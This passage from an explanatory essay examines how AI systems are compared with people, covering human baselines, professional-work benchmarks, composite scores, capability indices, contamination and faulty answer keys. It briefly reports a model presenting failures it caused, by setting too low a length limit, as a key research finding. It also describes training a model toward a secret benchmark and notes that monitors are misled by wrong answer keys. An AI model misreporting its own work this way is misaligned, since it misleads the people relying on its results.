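A system at the 99th percentile still does worse than one person in a hundred. The DeepMind researchers mention a somewhat stronger test, which is to score at or above the sample maximum on every faculty, but they warn that the uncertainty around a maximum is difficult to quantify. They also caution that even a highly representative sample is unlikely to capture the full range of human ability, so the third profile would need further scrutiny before anyone drew conclusions from it. (They are not entirely consistent about that profile. Their text puts it at the 99th percentile, but the caption of their illustration describes a system that outperforms the sample maximum.)

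Suppose 500 randomly chosen people take a test and a system matches their highest score. If another randomly chosen person takes the test and no two people tie, each of the 501 people is equally likely to have the highest score, so the chance that the new person beats the system is 1 in 501. In a population of one billion, that means about two million people would do better than the system.

Two million is the average over all the samples of 500 that a researcher might draw. The chance that more than a share *p* of the population is better than the best of *n* people is (1 − *p*)^*n*. For *n* = 500, the 95% range for the number of people better than the best of the sample is about 50,000 to 7.4 million in a billion, so the upper end is nearly 150 times the lower. The 99th percentile can be estimated more precisely. If 5 of the 500 people beat the system, the 95% range for the share of the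 whole population that would beat it is about 0.3% to 2.3%, so the upper end is only about seven times the lower.

Even if a system outperformed everyone in a random sample of ten million people, researchers should still expect about 100 people in a billion to do better than the system. Random sampling therefore cannot show that a system outperforms 100% of humans, as the top level of the Levels of AGI framework requires.

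The alternative is to find the best people and test them. This works in chess, where tournaments had already identified Garry Kasparov as the world's strongest player before IBM's Deep Blue played him. Most everyday and office tasks, such as planning delivery rounds, have no such tournaments, so a test can only show that a system beats the best person tested, who may not be the best in the world.

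### How researchers have measured people

Most benchmarks do not include a human baseline. In *Measuring what Matters* (2025), a review of language-model benchmarks, 146 papers present one and 305 do not. Those that do often don't report the conditions people were tested under. *HumanVQA* (2026) includes an audit of 101 benchmark reports for models that work with images. Of the reports, 49 give a human baseline, but only one states a time limit and only one gives the screen resolution. Time limits and screen resolution can both affect whether a person notices a small detail in a picture.

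An earlier wave of "superhuman" claims about AI rested on weak human baselines. By the early 2020s, AI systems had overtaken the human scores on several popular tests of English, and many people concluded that the systems understood language better than humans. Declerck, Tedeschi and colleagues (2023), in *What's the Meaning of Superhuman Performance in Today's NLU?*, investigated where the human scores had come from. One of their main cases was SuperGLUE, a set of ten language-understanding tasks. The best systems outperformed people on six of the ten, and the human baseline had fallen to eighth place overall.

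On almost all the tasks, the systems answered the full test set and people answered a small part of it. For BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions about short passages, people answered 100 questions, or about 3% of the set, and scored 89.0. One of the leading systems scored 92.4. Sampling error alone gives a human score based on 100 questions a margin of about 6 points either way, so chance could easily explain the system's 3.4-point lead.

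Pay and time also varied. Workers on a reading task called ReCoRD earned an average of $3.60 an hour, while those on BoolQ and several other tasks earned $23.75. Declerck and colleagues suspect that low pay is one reason people did so much worse than the systems on ReCoRD. Workers on SQuAD1.1, another reading test, were advised to complete five questions in two minutes.

The answer keys also contained mistakes. For a question about which factors change the motion of an object, the key marked "Mass of the object" as true and "The object's mass" as false. A system can learn accidental patterns in a dataset from its training examples and use them to give the expected answer, but a person who only reads the question cannot.

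Some flaws favoured the humans. For most SuperGLUE tasks, the human score came from a majority vote. If five people are each right 80% of the time and make their mistakes independently, their majority will be right 94% of the time. A system that scored 90% would lose to that majority even though it was more accurate than each person. For a task about word meanings, however, the researchers averaged people's individual scores, so the same leaderboard compared systems with a group's vote on most tasks and with an average person on this one.

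Declerck and colleagues concluded that there was no real evidence of superhuman performance, but that the evidence did not show people were better either. They wrote about specialized systems that are now far behind the best models, so their conclusion is mainly of historical interest, but a human baseline for a current model can have the same flaws.

Their recommendations include training people properly, paying them more, and reporting how many took part, how the researchers recruited them and what instructions they received. The most useful may be to publish each person's answers. Anyone could then calculate the median, the best score or the majority vote, and check a claim against whichever reference group they choose.

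*STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a standard for reporting chemical and biological tests of AI models, has similar requirements. Developers have to report the number of human participants, their qualifications and how they were recruited. They also have to describe the resources people had during the test and any differences from the AI's version. If there is no human baseline, they have to explain why a comparison would not be appropriate or feasible.

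For some questions, human answers are the only standard available. In *COGGYM*, Wu, Wang and colleagues (2026) ran 258 experiments from cognitive science on 50 language models. Many of the questions, such as who is to blame when several people contributed to a bad outcome, have no objectively correct answer. The researchers measured how closely the models' average answers followed people's, using *R*², which is 1 when the two rise and fall together perfectly. The best models reached 0.59 on the text experiments, compared with 0.93 between two halves of the human data. These scores measure resemblance to people, so a model cannot be superhuman on them. A low score does not show that a model is worse than people, because avoiding a common human bias would also lower the score.

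### Comparison with paid professionals

Another approach is to compare a system's work with what a professional produced for the same job. Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues (2025) did this for OpenAI in *GDPval*. They built tasks from the work of professionals with an average of 14 years' experience, covering 44 occupations in the nine sectors that contribute most to US economic output, and released 220 of the tasks. In October 2025 they reported that the best models' work was approaching the experts' in quality, and that performance was improving roughly linearly over time.

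The same month, *Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues, 2025) found that the best AI agent matched professionals on only 2.5% of projects. This benchmark and GDPval both compare AI with working professionals, so the choice of people does not explain the gap between their results. The difference in tasks probably explains much of it. Mazeika and colleagues describe GDPval as covering specific kinds of task that many professions share, such as writing and web search. Their own benchmark consists of complete freelance projects, including architecture, game development and video production.

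To build it, they recruited 358 freelancers through the online marketplace Upwork and bought samples of their past work. They added some projects from other sources and kept 240 in total, across 23 categories. They left out physical work, projects that involve dealing with other people, and some work that is hard to assess online. Each project includes the client's brief, any files needed, and the professional's finished work. Half of the projects took the professional more than 11.5 hours, and the average price was about $630.

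An AI agent gets the same brief and files. Trained evaluators then compare its work with the professional's and choose one of three grades:

1. The agent's work does not satisfy the brief as well as the professional's, or its quality is so much lower that a reasonable client would reject it.
2. The agent's work satisfies the brief as well as the professional's, and a reasonable client would accept it.
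3. The agent's work meets the second standard and is better overall than the professional's.

The automation rate is the percentage of projects that receive a 2 or a 3. It has risen quickly.

| Date | Leading agent | Automation rate | Equivalent number of projects out of 240 |
|---|---|---|---|
| October 2025 | Manus | 2.5% | 6 |
| July 2026 | Claude Fable 5 | 15.8% | 38 |
| November 2026 | Claude Fable 5.2 | 41.3% | 99 |

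The July figure is from the Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation*, and the November figure is from Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026). Anthropic also reported about 21% for both Claude Opus 5.5 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra.

Some of the improvement between October and July may have come from a new harness rather than from newer models. The Chinese technology outlet 新智元 reported in *AI打工大排行* (2026) that the harness used in the July tests had a second agent inspect the work as a demanding client would and send it back for correction. Each agent had up to 24 hours for a project. The spending limit per project was $150 for Fable 5, which costs more for the same amount of text, and $50 for the others, compared with the freelancers' median price of $200. The outlet gave Fable 5's score as 16.1%, based on the 218 of its 240 projects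 that evaluators had graded by then. If it had failed the other 22, it would have scored 14.6%, still well ahead of Opus 4.8 at 8.3%.

Even an automation rate of 100% would not establish superhuman performance, because ties count as successes and an agent could reach 100% by equalling the professional every time. To show superiority, evaluators would have to report the third grade separately, and it would have to be much more common than the first. Fable 5.2's score means its work fell short of the professional's on 58.7% of projects.

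Each project also has work from only one professional. An agent that matches that work has reached parity with that person on that job, but other people in the same trade may be much better. The freelancers were experienced, with an average of 89 previous jobs on Upwork, but the average project paid only about $22 an hour, less than the world's best architects charge. A tougher test would give each brief to ten professionals and compare the agent with the best result. Even then, by the same reasoning as for the sample of 500, an eleventh professional from the same pool would beat the best of the ten about one time in eleven.

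In another respect, the benchmark puts the agents at a disadvantage. Every human result in it is a success, because the freelancers submitted past work and the researchers kept only projects that a professional had completed properly. A second freelancer given the same brief would sometimes do worse than the first, so a typical professional might score well below 100%.

Mazeika and colleagues also rate agents on the Elo scale, which chess players use to compare their strength. They set the human rating at 1,000, and a 400-point difference corresponds to odds of 10 to 1. An automation rate of 50% means even odds, and therefore a rating of 1,000. Fable 5.2's 41.3% corresponds to about 940. That is close to human parity, even though clients would have had reason to prefer the freelancer's work on most of the projects. Giving the same briefs to a second group of freelancers would show what automation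 rate a typical professional achieves.

An employer's standard does not depend on any one person's work. In *We tried to automate Epoch*, Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026) tested models on tasks from their workplace, the research group Epoch AI, and judged the results as they would judge a colleague's. The best models, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, met 65% of the requirements on average, but Epoch would have rejected or revised the work on every task. In one pilot experiment, Astra set the answer length limit too low, so 22% of runs could not return an answer. It then presented these failures as a key finding about the models it was testing. In November, *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) reported that the newer models had not met the standard for an employee either.

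Hong and colleagues removed a simple chart-making task because Fable 5.1 could usually do it acceptably in one try, so the 65% leaves out some work that AI can already do. A score of 100% would mean that Epoch could hand the tasks over to AI, but not that the AI was better than Epoch's staff, who have to meet the same standard.

Ben Mann, a co-founder of Anthropic, has proposed leaving the judgement to employers. As Fletcher and Khan describe it, an agent passes Mann's "Economic Turing Test" for a job if it does the work and the employer decides to hire it without knowing that it is an AI. Mann would say that "transformative AI", a term he prefers to AGI, had arrived once AI could pass the test for half of all jobs, weighted by pay. For each job, the test would then compare the AI with the other people the employer could have hired at the time.

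## Combining many scores into one number

A test of general ability produces many scores, but people following AI progress usually want one. Anyone combining them has to decide how far a high score in one ability can make up for a low score in another, which is called compensability. Some methods start from a theory of human abilities and average the scores. Others start from existing benchmarks and use statistics to place every AI model on a common scale.

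### The AGI Score

The best-known total of the first kind comes from *A Definition of AGI*, in which Hendrycks and colleagues compare an AI with a well-educated adult. They test ten broad abilities taken from the Cattell-Horn-Carroll (CHC) theory and make each worth 10% of the total. Psychologists developed this theory from more than a century of factor analysis, a technique for finding groups of tests on which the same people tend to do well. They treat each group as evidence of an underlying ability.

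| Domain (10% each) | What it covers | GPT-4 (2023) | GPT-5 (2025) |
|---|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | Common sense, science, history, culture | 8 | 9 |
| Reading and writing | Recognising words, understanding documents, writing clearly | 6 | 10 |
| Mathematics | Arithmetic, algebra, geometry, probability, calculus | 4 | 10 |
| On-the-spot reasoning | Solving unfamiliar problems | 0 | 7 |
| Working memory | Holding information in mind and changing it | 2 | 4 |
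| Long-term memory storage | Learning new things and keeping them | 0 | 0 |
| Long-term memory retrieval | Recalling things fluently without inventing them | 4 | 4 |
| Visual processing | Understanding and producing images and video | 0 | 4 |
| Auditory processing | Speech, rhythm and music | 0 | 6 |
| Speed | Doing simple tasks quickly | 3 | 3 |
| **AGI Score** | | **27** | **57** |

An early version of the paper gave GPT-5 a score of 58%, 30 points above GPT-4. A third of that gain came from images and sound, which GPT-4 could not process in these tests. Both models scored zero for storing long-term memories. The example questions for that domain include recalling a grocery list from an earlier conversation and formatting a balance sheet to a standard the user explained earlier in the week. Both models are now far behind the best ones, so their totals are more useful for showing how the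 method works than for judging AI in late 2026.

The framework lists tasks with examples but has no fixed set of questions. Anyone can grade a system by hand, using the best tests available at the time. This makes it harder for a developer to train a model on the answers, but two graders can reach different totals for the same model.

Each domain also has a maximum of 10 points. A system that proves theorems no mathematician could prove gets the same 10 points for mathematics as a highly proficient adult, so an AGI Score cannot show that a system surpasses people. But the cap also limits how much a strength in one domain can make up for a weakness in another. In the earlier five-task table, a 40-point lead in mathematics offset more than half of the 75-point deficit in reading clocks. Capping each task at the human score would remove that offset.

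Below the cap, a high score in one ability can still offset a low score in another, and Hendrycks and colleagues warn about this. A system could score 90% in total with 0% for memory storage and be "functionally impaired by a form of 'amnesia'". They recommend publishing all ten scores alongside the total, and they accept that other weights could be reasonable. They also compare intelligence to an engine whose power depends on its weakest part, which is hard to reconcile with their formula. The formula would give 90% to an engine with nine perfect parts and no fuel pump, even though that engine would not run.

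### Averages that penalise weak spots

Fourati (2025), in *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI*, proposes a stricter total. It uses the generalised mean, a family of averages with an adjustable exponent *p*:

> AGI_p = ((*s*₁^*p* + *s*₂^*p* + … + *s*ₙ^*p*) / *n*)^(1/*p*)

Here *s*₁ to *s*ₙ are the scores in *n* domains, each from 0 to 100. If *p* = 1, the formula gives the ordinary average, or arithmetic mean. It is undefined at *p* = 0, but as *p* approaches 0 the result approaches the geometric mean, which is the *n*th root of the product of the scores. If *p* = −1, it gives the harmonic mean, which is *n* divided by the sum of 1/*s* for all the scores. Lowering *p* gives weak scores more influence, and as *p* falls towards minus infinity the result approaches the lowest score.

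Fourati does not choose a single exponent. The coherence measure is the average of AGI_p over every exponent from −1 to 1:

> AGI_AUC = ½ ∫ AGI_p d*p*, from *p* = −1 to *p* = 1

AUC stands for "area under the curve". The table below applies these formulas to two invented systems. The first scores 100 in nine domains and 1 in the tenth, and the second scores 60 in all ten. The last two columns show Fourati's results for the real models, based on the early 58% version.

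| Exponent | Nine at 100, one at 1 | Ten at 60 | GPT-4 | GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (arithmetic mean) | 90.1 | 60 | 27 | 58 |
| 0.5 | 82.8 | 60 | 16 | 50 |
| 0 (geometric mean) | 63.1 | 60 | 0 | 16 |
| −0.5 | 27.7 | 60 | 0 | 0 |
| −1 (harmonic mean) | 9.2 | 60 | 0 | 0 |
| Coherence measure | 56 | 60 | 7 | 24 |

The uneven system is 30 points ahead on the arithmetic mean, 3 points ahead on the geometric mean, and 51 points behind on the harmonic mean. It also comes second on the coherence measure. A company could therefore reverse the ranking by choosing a different average, without changing either system.

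The geometric mean multiplies scores together, so GPT-5's zero for memory storage should make its mean zero. It is 16 because Fourati replaces every zero with one millionth of a full score. The result depends heavily on that replacement value. If GPT-5 had scored 1% for memory storage, its geometric mean would have been 39 and its coherence measure 36, up from 24, while its arithmetic mean would have risen by only 0.1. Few tests can distinguish a score of 1% from zero. A system that succeeds 1% of the time has a 61% chance of failing every item in a 50-item test.

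Fourati also models a hypothetical successor to GPT-5 that scores 30% for memory storage and otherwise matches GPT-5. Its arithmetic mean would be 61, but by Fourati's formula its coherence measure would be about 55, more than double GPT-5's. More than a third of that gain would come from raising the memory storage score from 0% to 1%.

The strict averages also depend on how finely testers divide abilities. GPT-5 scored 60% for auditory processing because it did well at recognising speech and fairly well at producing it, but it scored zero for distinguishing the sounds within words, keeping a rhythm and judging music. When Fourati applies the geometric mean inside each domain, auditory processing falls from 60% to almost nothing. On-the-spot reasoning falls from 70% to 19%, or to 5% if every skill in the domain has equal weight.

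People would lose points in the same way. Many well-educated adults cannot keep a beat, and if the list included enough narrow skills, almost everyone would score zero on at least one. Hendrycks and colleagues say that 100% represents a highly proficient person who has mastered everything tested, so a typical graduate would score less. Anyone who uses a strict average to compare an AI with people should calculate both scores with the same formula.

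### What would justify an exponent?

The exponent affects how far a system appears to be from 100%, and whether it passes a lower threshold such as 90%. It doesn't affect whether the system has reached 100%. No domain score can exceed 100%, so any of these averages equals 100% only when all ten domain scores do.

One way to choose is to look at how the work combines the abilities. Each of these simple cases leads to a different average:

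- Every task needs one ability, and all ten abilities come up equally often. If the scores are success rates, the arithmetic mean is the share of tasks that the system completes.
- Every task needs all ten abilities, one after another, and any failure ruins the result. If failures are independent, the overall success rate is the product of the ten rates. The geometric mean ranks systems in the same order as the product.
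- Every job has ten equal parts, and the scores measure how fast the system does each. The harmonic mean gives its speed on the whole job.
- The claim is that the system meets a standard in every ability. Only the lowest score matters.

In the second case, the system with nine scores of 100 and one of 1 would complete 1% of its tasks. Its geometric mean of 63.1 is useful for ranking it against other systems, but is much higher than its success rate would be.

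Real work mixes these cases, and a system can sometimes use one ability in place of another. Hendrycks and colleagues call such workarounds "capability contortions". For example, a model that cannot store new memories can reread all its earlier notes each time, using its large working memory instead. They object that this takes a lot of computation and fails when a task needs days or weeks of accumulated information. So working memory can make up for poor storage in an hour-long task but not a month-long one, and a single exponent cannot describe both.

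Fourati gives several reasons for penalising uneven profiles. Complex engineered systems often fail at their weakest part, and people with poor working memory also tend to reason less well. People who are good at one mental task tend to be good at others too. These reasons cast doubt on the arithmetic mean, but they do not show that the exponents from −1 to 1 should all count equally. Evidence about people also may not apply to AI. GPT-5 got full marks in mathematics without being able to store a memory, a combination that would be extraordinary in a person.

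Fourati also compares the results with scores on harder benchmarks. On the puzzle benchmark ARC-AGI-2, GPT-5 scored about 18% in its Pro version and 10% in another, which is closer to its coherence measure of 24% than to its 58% average. GPT-4 scored roughly 6% on a set of difficult reasoning tasks, close to its coherence measure of 7%. This is weak support, because it covers two models and uses a different benchmark for each. The scores also depend on how hard the questions are. If ARC-AGI-2 had more easy puzzles, GPT-5 might have scored 58% on it, and the same argument would have favoured the arithmetic mean. It would be better to calculate totals for many models with several exponents and see which exponent best predicts how well the models do in real jobs.

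The weights need justification as well. In *Using Profiles of Cognitive Capability to Assess AI Suitability for Workplace Tasks*, Prunty, Tešić and colleagues (2026) asked 410 employees in six occupational fields how important each of 18 abilities was for their work, then used the answers as weights to match six AI systems to tasks. These weights have a clearer basis than equal weights because they come from people who do the work. However, Prunty and colleagues acknowledge that their score does not account for whether a system has enough of each ability to do the task. A system can therefore get a high weighted total while lacking an essential ability.

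### Capability indices

The other kind of total starts from existing benchmark results. These are difficult to average because developers test different models on different benchmarks, and 80% on an easy benchmark may be less impressive than 20% on a hard one. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, address this with a method similar to item response theory, which examiners use to compare students who took different tests. They assume that each model has a single level of capability and each benchmark a single level of difficulty:

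> score(*m*, *b*) = σ(α_b × (*C*_m − *D*_b))

- *C*_m is the capability of model *m*.
- *D*_b is the difficulty of benchmark *b*, on the same scale.
- α_b is the slope of the benchmark, which determines how quickly scores rise with capability.
- σ is the logistic function, σ(*x*) = 1/(1 + *e*^(−*x*)), an S-shaped curve that turns any number into a score between 0% and 100%.

A model whose capability equals a benchmark's difficulty scores 50%. Ho and colleagues estimate GPT-4's capability at 1.60 and GPT-5's, on its high reasoning setting, at 2.65. On an invented benchmark with a difficulty of 2 and a slope of 3, the formula predicts scores of 23% for GPT-4 and 88% for GPT-5.

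A computer finds the capabilities, difficulties and slopes that best fit all the known scores at once. Suppose model A scores 50% on one benchmark and model B scores 50% on another. Nobody can tell from this which model is better. But if a third model scores 80% on A's benchmark and 20% on B's, B's benchmark is probably harder and B is probably the more capable model. Ho and colleagues used 1,324 scores from 179 models and 38 benchmarks, only about a fifth of the possible pairings of model and benchmark.

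Epoch AI publishes a continuously updated version called the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI). It arbitrarily sets Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150. The scale has no maximum, and a score is meaningful only in comparison with another model's. By June 2026 the index combined 41 benchmarks. Claude Fable 5.2 set a record of 174 in November, according to Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026) in *The Epoch Brief*.

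The same month, Epoch AI changed its statistical method. In *Updating the ECI methodology to use a Bayesian model*, Barry says the new version gives better-justified estimates of uncertainty. Tim H (2026) soon pointed out a weakness at the top of the scale in *Epoch's newly Bayesian ECI is sensitive to how 100% scores are clipped*. The logistic curve never reaches 100%, so a perfect score would imply infinite capability, and analysts have to replace it with a slightly lower score. With a slope of 1, replacing it with 99% places a model 4.6 units above the benchmark's difficulty, while 99.9% places it 6.9 units above. The strongest models get the most perfect scores, so this choice most affects the models that might be superhuman.

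Anthropic has its own version of the index. According to *Epoch AI*, a set of reference notes on the organisation of that name, Anthropic's version covers about 300 models and uses hundreds of benchmarks, most of them internal. Few of these results overlap with Epoch AI's, so scores on the two indexes are not directly comparable.

### The case for one number

The main argument for a single number is that AI models which do well on one benchmark usually do well on others. Ho and colleagues checked how closely their formula reproduced the actual scores. On benchmarks with more than 40 results, the average *R*² was 0.81, where 1 would be a perfect match. This was an easy test because the formula had already been fitted to those scores. They also ran a harder test, predicting a model's time horizon, which is the length of the tasks it can complete at a given success rate, measured by how long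 they take people. They fitted the relationship on about 60% of the models and tested it on the rest. The single capability number predicted the logarithm of the time horizon with an *R*² of 0.85, compared with a median of 0.62 for the 18 individual benchmarks with enough data.

One scale can also show trends that individual benchmarks miss. The earliest language models would all score 0% on a very hard mathematics benchmark, and the latest would all score nearly 100% on an easy one, so neither benchmark can track progress from the earliest models to the latest. An index can, because it links the two benchmarks through others of intermediate difficulty. Epoch AI found that the best ECI score grew almost twice as fast in the two years after April 2024 as in the two years before. This would have been hard to notice from a series of benchmarks that each stayed useful for only a year or two.

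The speed-up may not apply equally to all capabilities. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) examined four measures of progress and found strong evidence of acceleration in three, including the ECI. All three rely heavily on mathematics and programming, where models are easier to train because computers can check the answers. The fourth, in which models get only five attempts at unusual machine-learning problems and no outside tools, showed no acceleration, although it had less data from before the change.

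"Twice as fast" also assumes that every point on the scale represents the same amount of progress. Epoch AI says that a rise from 100 to 110 should in theory be as impressive as one from 140 to 150. Lewis (2026), in *General capability*, argues that no measure of AI capability has equal units as degrees Celsius do. He has a point, because the equal units come from assuming a logistic curve. If someone stretched the upper half of the scale and adjusted the curves to match, the formula would predict the same benchmark scores, but recent progress would look faster. The order of the models would stay the same, so the index is better evidence of their ranking than of the size of the gaps between them.

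AI companies are also considering single numbers as a basis for safety limits. In November 2026 OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, proposed that companies agree on limits based on pretraining loss and other measurements, and not cross each limit until they had become better at understanding and monitoring their models. Pretraining loss measures how badly a model predicts text it has not seen, before developers train it further to solve problems and follow instructions. OpenAI published figures for 13 models, measured on text from its own codebase. Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026) calculated in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* that this loss had fallen about seven times faster since early 2026 than from 2022 to 2025.

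Kaplan (2026), replying for Anthropic in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, calls loss an excellent research tool but finds three drawbacks in using it as a limit. One is that loss does not reflect reinforcement learning, the later stage in which models practise tasks and developers reward good results. Lorica (2026), in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, notes that OpenAI's GPT-4o and o3 had roughly the same loss but capability scores of 127 and 149. A company that had reached a limit on loss could keep improving its models through reinforcement learning, and the limit would give it a reason to do so. A capability index would register that improvement, but only in abilities that its benchmarks test.

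### Abilities that few benchmarks test

Two tests can correlate strongly without measuring the same ability. Among schoolchildren, shoe size correlates with reading ability because older children have bigger feet and have had more lessons. Newer AI models have similarly had more computing power and better training than older ones, so their scores tend to rise together on tests of quite different skills. Correlations across several years of models therefore give little evidence about whether a particular model has a serious weakness.

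An ability that every model lacks has little effect on an index. Suppose someone adds a benchmark of long-term memory storage and all the models score zero. A very high difficulty rating for the benchmark can account for these results without lowering any model's estimated capability. If nobody adds such a benchmark, the ability has no effect at all. The AGI Score, by contrast, would deduct 10 points from every model for lacking this ability.

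An ability that few benchmarks test also has little influence on the combined score. If one benchmark out of 41 tests memory, a model can reach a very high score while failing it. Ho and colleagues add that splitting one benchmark into two similar halves roughly doubles its weight, even though the questions are the same. They think their collection probably leans towards fields such as mathematics and reasoning. Epoch AI's *Domain-specific ECI* recalculates the index with benchmarks from one field at a time, which shows how the choice of tests affects scores.

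Some weaknesses show up in the differences between predicted and actual scores. In Ho and colleagues' data, several Claude models did better than predicted on a programming benchmark and worse on one that involves recognising places from images, while Google's Gemini models did better than predicted on the second. Greg Burnham of Epoch AI analysed essentially the same data and found that two factors explained most of the variation. The first was general capability, and he called the second "Claudiness", meaning strong programming combined with poor vision and mathematics. But this kind of analysis can only find abilities in which the tested models differ, so it would miss a weakness they all share.

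The single-number assumption is most misleading when comparing AI with people. According to the formula, if the slopes are positive, the more capable of two models should do better on every benchmark. This is roughly true of successive AI models but not of AI and people. The system in the five-task table is far ahead of people in mathematics and far behind them in reading clocks. An index fitted to all five results would put the system and the people almost level, which describes neither mathematics nor clock reading well. Fable 5.2's score of 174 shows that it is ahead of other models, but cannot show that it has overtaken people, even on the tasks in the index.

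Starting from a theory of human abilities avoids some of these problems, but it can also leave abilities out. Factor analysis finds abilities by studying how people differ, so it can miss something that nearly every adult does equally well. Similarly, Prunty and colleagues point out that employers look for the skills that distinguish candidates because they can assume that all adults share the more basic ones. They cannot assume this about an AI system, so a test built to distinguish between people may leave out an ability the system lacks.

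## What a benchmark score leaves uncertain

To produce each score that goes into a combined total, researchers have to choose tasks, write the correct answers, connect the model to the test through software, run it and grade the results. A mistake or an arbitrary choice at any of these steps can change the score, sometimes by more than the gap between the model's score and that of the people it is compared with.

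### What the tasks measure

Construct validity is the degree to which a test measures the ability it is said to measure. A written driving test is a poor measure of driving because someone who has never driven can pass it. *Measuring what Matters*, the 2025 review that found so few human baselines, was mainly about construct validity. *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* lists it as one of three main sources of uncertainty in a capability estimate, along with poorly designed tasks and random variation between runs.

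A test that works well for people may not work for a model. The University of Sydney's *AI is failing 'Humanity's Last Exam'* (2026) gives the example of the bar exam. A graduate who passes will probably make a competent lawyer, because people who can answer the questions usually have the other abilities that legal work requires. A model might answer them just as well and still be unable to advise a nervous client. But Ho and colleagues could predict how long a task a model would complete by using its scores on other benchmarks, so the Sydney article goes too far in concluding that such tests measure only an AI's performance on the test.

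Humanity's Last Exam consists of 2,500 expert-level questions from nearly 1,000 contributors, and 41% of them are about mathematics. The organisers tested each question on leading AI models and rejected any that a model got right. When they released the exam in early 2025, GPT-4o scored 2.7% and o1, then OpenAI's strongest model, scored 8%. These scores were low partly because of the filter. A student tested only on questions they had just got wrong would score close to zero, however much they knew. Humanity's Last Exam also warns that a high score "would not alone suggest autonomous research capabilities or artificial general intelligence".

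Gains on one kind of benchmark may not carry over to another. *On the Measure of a Model* (Dhar, Oldenburg and Søgaard, 2025) compared models' scores on the ARC-AGI puzzles with their ratings on LMArena, where people vote for the answer they prefer. Models with higher ARC-AGI scores did not always have higher LMArena ratings, and strong puzzle scores did not reliably go with strong results on practical tasks such as programming. These mismatches don't show which test is flawed, since LMArena voters may prefer a pleasant style to a correct answer.

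ARC Prize's *Results* page has a clearer example. Inkling 2 Small, from Thinking Machines, and Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 5.5 both score 96.5% on ARC-AGI-1, and they score 81.7% and 83.9%, respectively, on ARC-AGI-2. Both benchmarks consist of static puzzles. On ARC-AGI-3, which consists of interactive games, Inkling 2 Small scores 2.6% and Sonnet 5.5 scores 72.4%. Some of that gap could come from the software used in the tests, but the puzzle scores did not indicate that there would be one.

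### Test items in the training data

A score is contaminated if the model's training data included the test items or something very close to them. Suppose a model scores 80% on a test of 100 questions, and 30 of the questions were in its training data along with their answers. If it memorized all 30 answers, it got 50 of the other 70 questions right, so it would score only about 71% on new questions.

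Keeping a test secret prevents direct memorisation, but developers can still train for the test without seeing it. The ARC Prize Foundation's *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), the paper that introduced the benchmark, describes how. A model generates new puzzles in the style of the public examples and solves them, a computer checks the solutions, and the developer trains the model on the correct ones. After millions of rounds, most of the secret puzzles will closely resemble ones the model has already practised.

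The foundation believes something like this happened with ARC-AGI-1 and ARC-AGI-2, whether or not anyone intended it. Models receive these puzzles as grids of numbers, each standing for a colour. When the foundation tested Google's Gemini 3 Deep Think, the prompt did not mention ARC-AGI or explain the colour code. The model's reasoning still used the correct code, referring to "Green (3)" and "Magenta (6)", so it had almost certainly seen ARC-AGI data in training. This is not evidence that it had seen the secret puzzles, because the format has been public since 2019.

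ARC-AGI-3 has 25 public games and 110 private ones. The private games are harder and work differently by design, so practice on the public ones should help less. The foundation reserves 55 of the private games for a competition in which entrants' programs run offline. It uses the other 55 to test models that companies provide only over the internet, which requires sending the games to the companies' servers, with a small risk of a leak. The strongest models are available only this way, so researchers cannot test them on the best-protected games without giving up some of that protection.

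### Wrong answer keys

Yeadon, Juárez and colleagues (2026), in *The Answer Is Not the Argument*, closely reviewed 99 physics questions from Humanity's Last Exam and found that 16 of the official answers were incorrect or physically impossible. Other questions had more than one defensible answer. For example, one question about how long a material lasts under repeated loading requires the solver to choose a maximum number of cycles. Ten million and one million are equally standard choices, but the answer key uses ten million, so a model that chooses one million is marked wrong.

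If 16% of the answers in a key are wrong, a physicist who answers every question correctly will score 84%. A system that scores 95% must have matched the key's wrong answers on at least 11% of the questions, which is better evidence that it has seen the key than that it is superhuman at physics. GPT-6 Astra scored 57.2% on the whole exam with tools, according to the AGI Society. If the other subjects had the same error rate as these physics questions, and Astra lost the mark on every faulty question, it answered about 68% of the sound questions correctly.

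The exam's filter may have increased the share of questions with wrong answers in the key. Suppose contributors submit 1,000 questions, of which 50 have wrong answers, and leading models can solve 70% of the other 950. The filter removes those 665 questions but few or none of the 50, because a model that answers one of the 50 correctly is marked wrong. About 335 questions remain, and the share with wrong answers has risen from 5% to about 15%.

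A model can also reach the right answer through bad reasoning. Yeadon and colleagues collected 237 solutions from three leading models and corrected the faulty answer keys before grading them. Of the 154 solutions that reached the right answer, 24 contained an error along the way. AI monitors that check solutions still need a correct key. When the researchers gave the monitors a wrong answer and told them it was known to be correct, the monitors reported errors in sound solutions 58 percentage points more often.

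### How ARC-AGI-3 works

Even if the questions and answers are sound, a score depends on the harness, the software around the model. ARC-AGI-3, a benchmark made up of games, shows how large this effect can be. In each game, the player sees a 64 × 64 grid of coloured cells and can press a few keys, undo a move or click on a cell. The player has to discover the rules and the goal by experimenting, and later levels combine ideas from earlier ones. The games avoid words, numbers and familiar symbols, as Chollet recommended.

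The score depends on how many actions the AI needs compared with people:

> level score = (*h* / *a*)², up to a maximum of 115%

- *h* is the human baseline, the median number of actions among people who completed the level.
- *a* is the number of actions the AI took.

Only moves in the game count as actions, so an AI can think for any length of time between moves without lowering its score. If it takes twice as many actions as the baseline, it scores 25% for the level, and if it takes ten times as many, it scores 1%. An unfinished level scores zero. Later levels count for more, so in a game with five levels the weights are 1/15, 2/15, 3/15, 4/15 and 5/15. A game's score cannot exceed the weighted share of levels that the AI completed, and the final result is the average of all the game scores.

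The same total score can result from very different performances. An AI could score 62.7% by finishing every level with about 26% more actions than the baseline, or by matching the baseline in 63% of the games and completing no levels in the rest. The formula can even rank an AI that gets stuck above one that finishes. Matching the baseline on the first three of five levels and then failing scores 40%, while completing all five with twice as many actions scores 25%.

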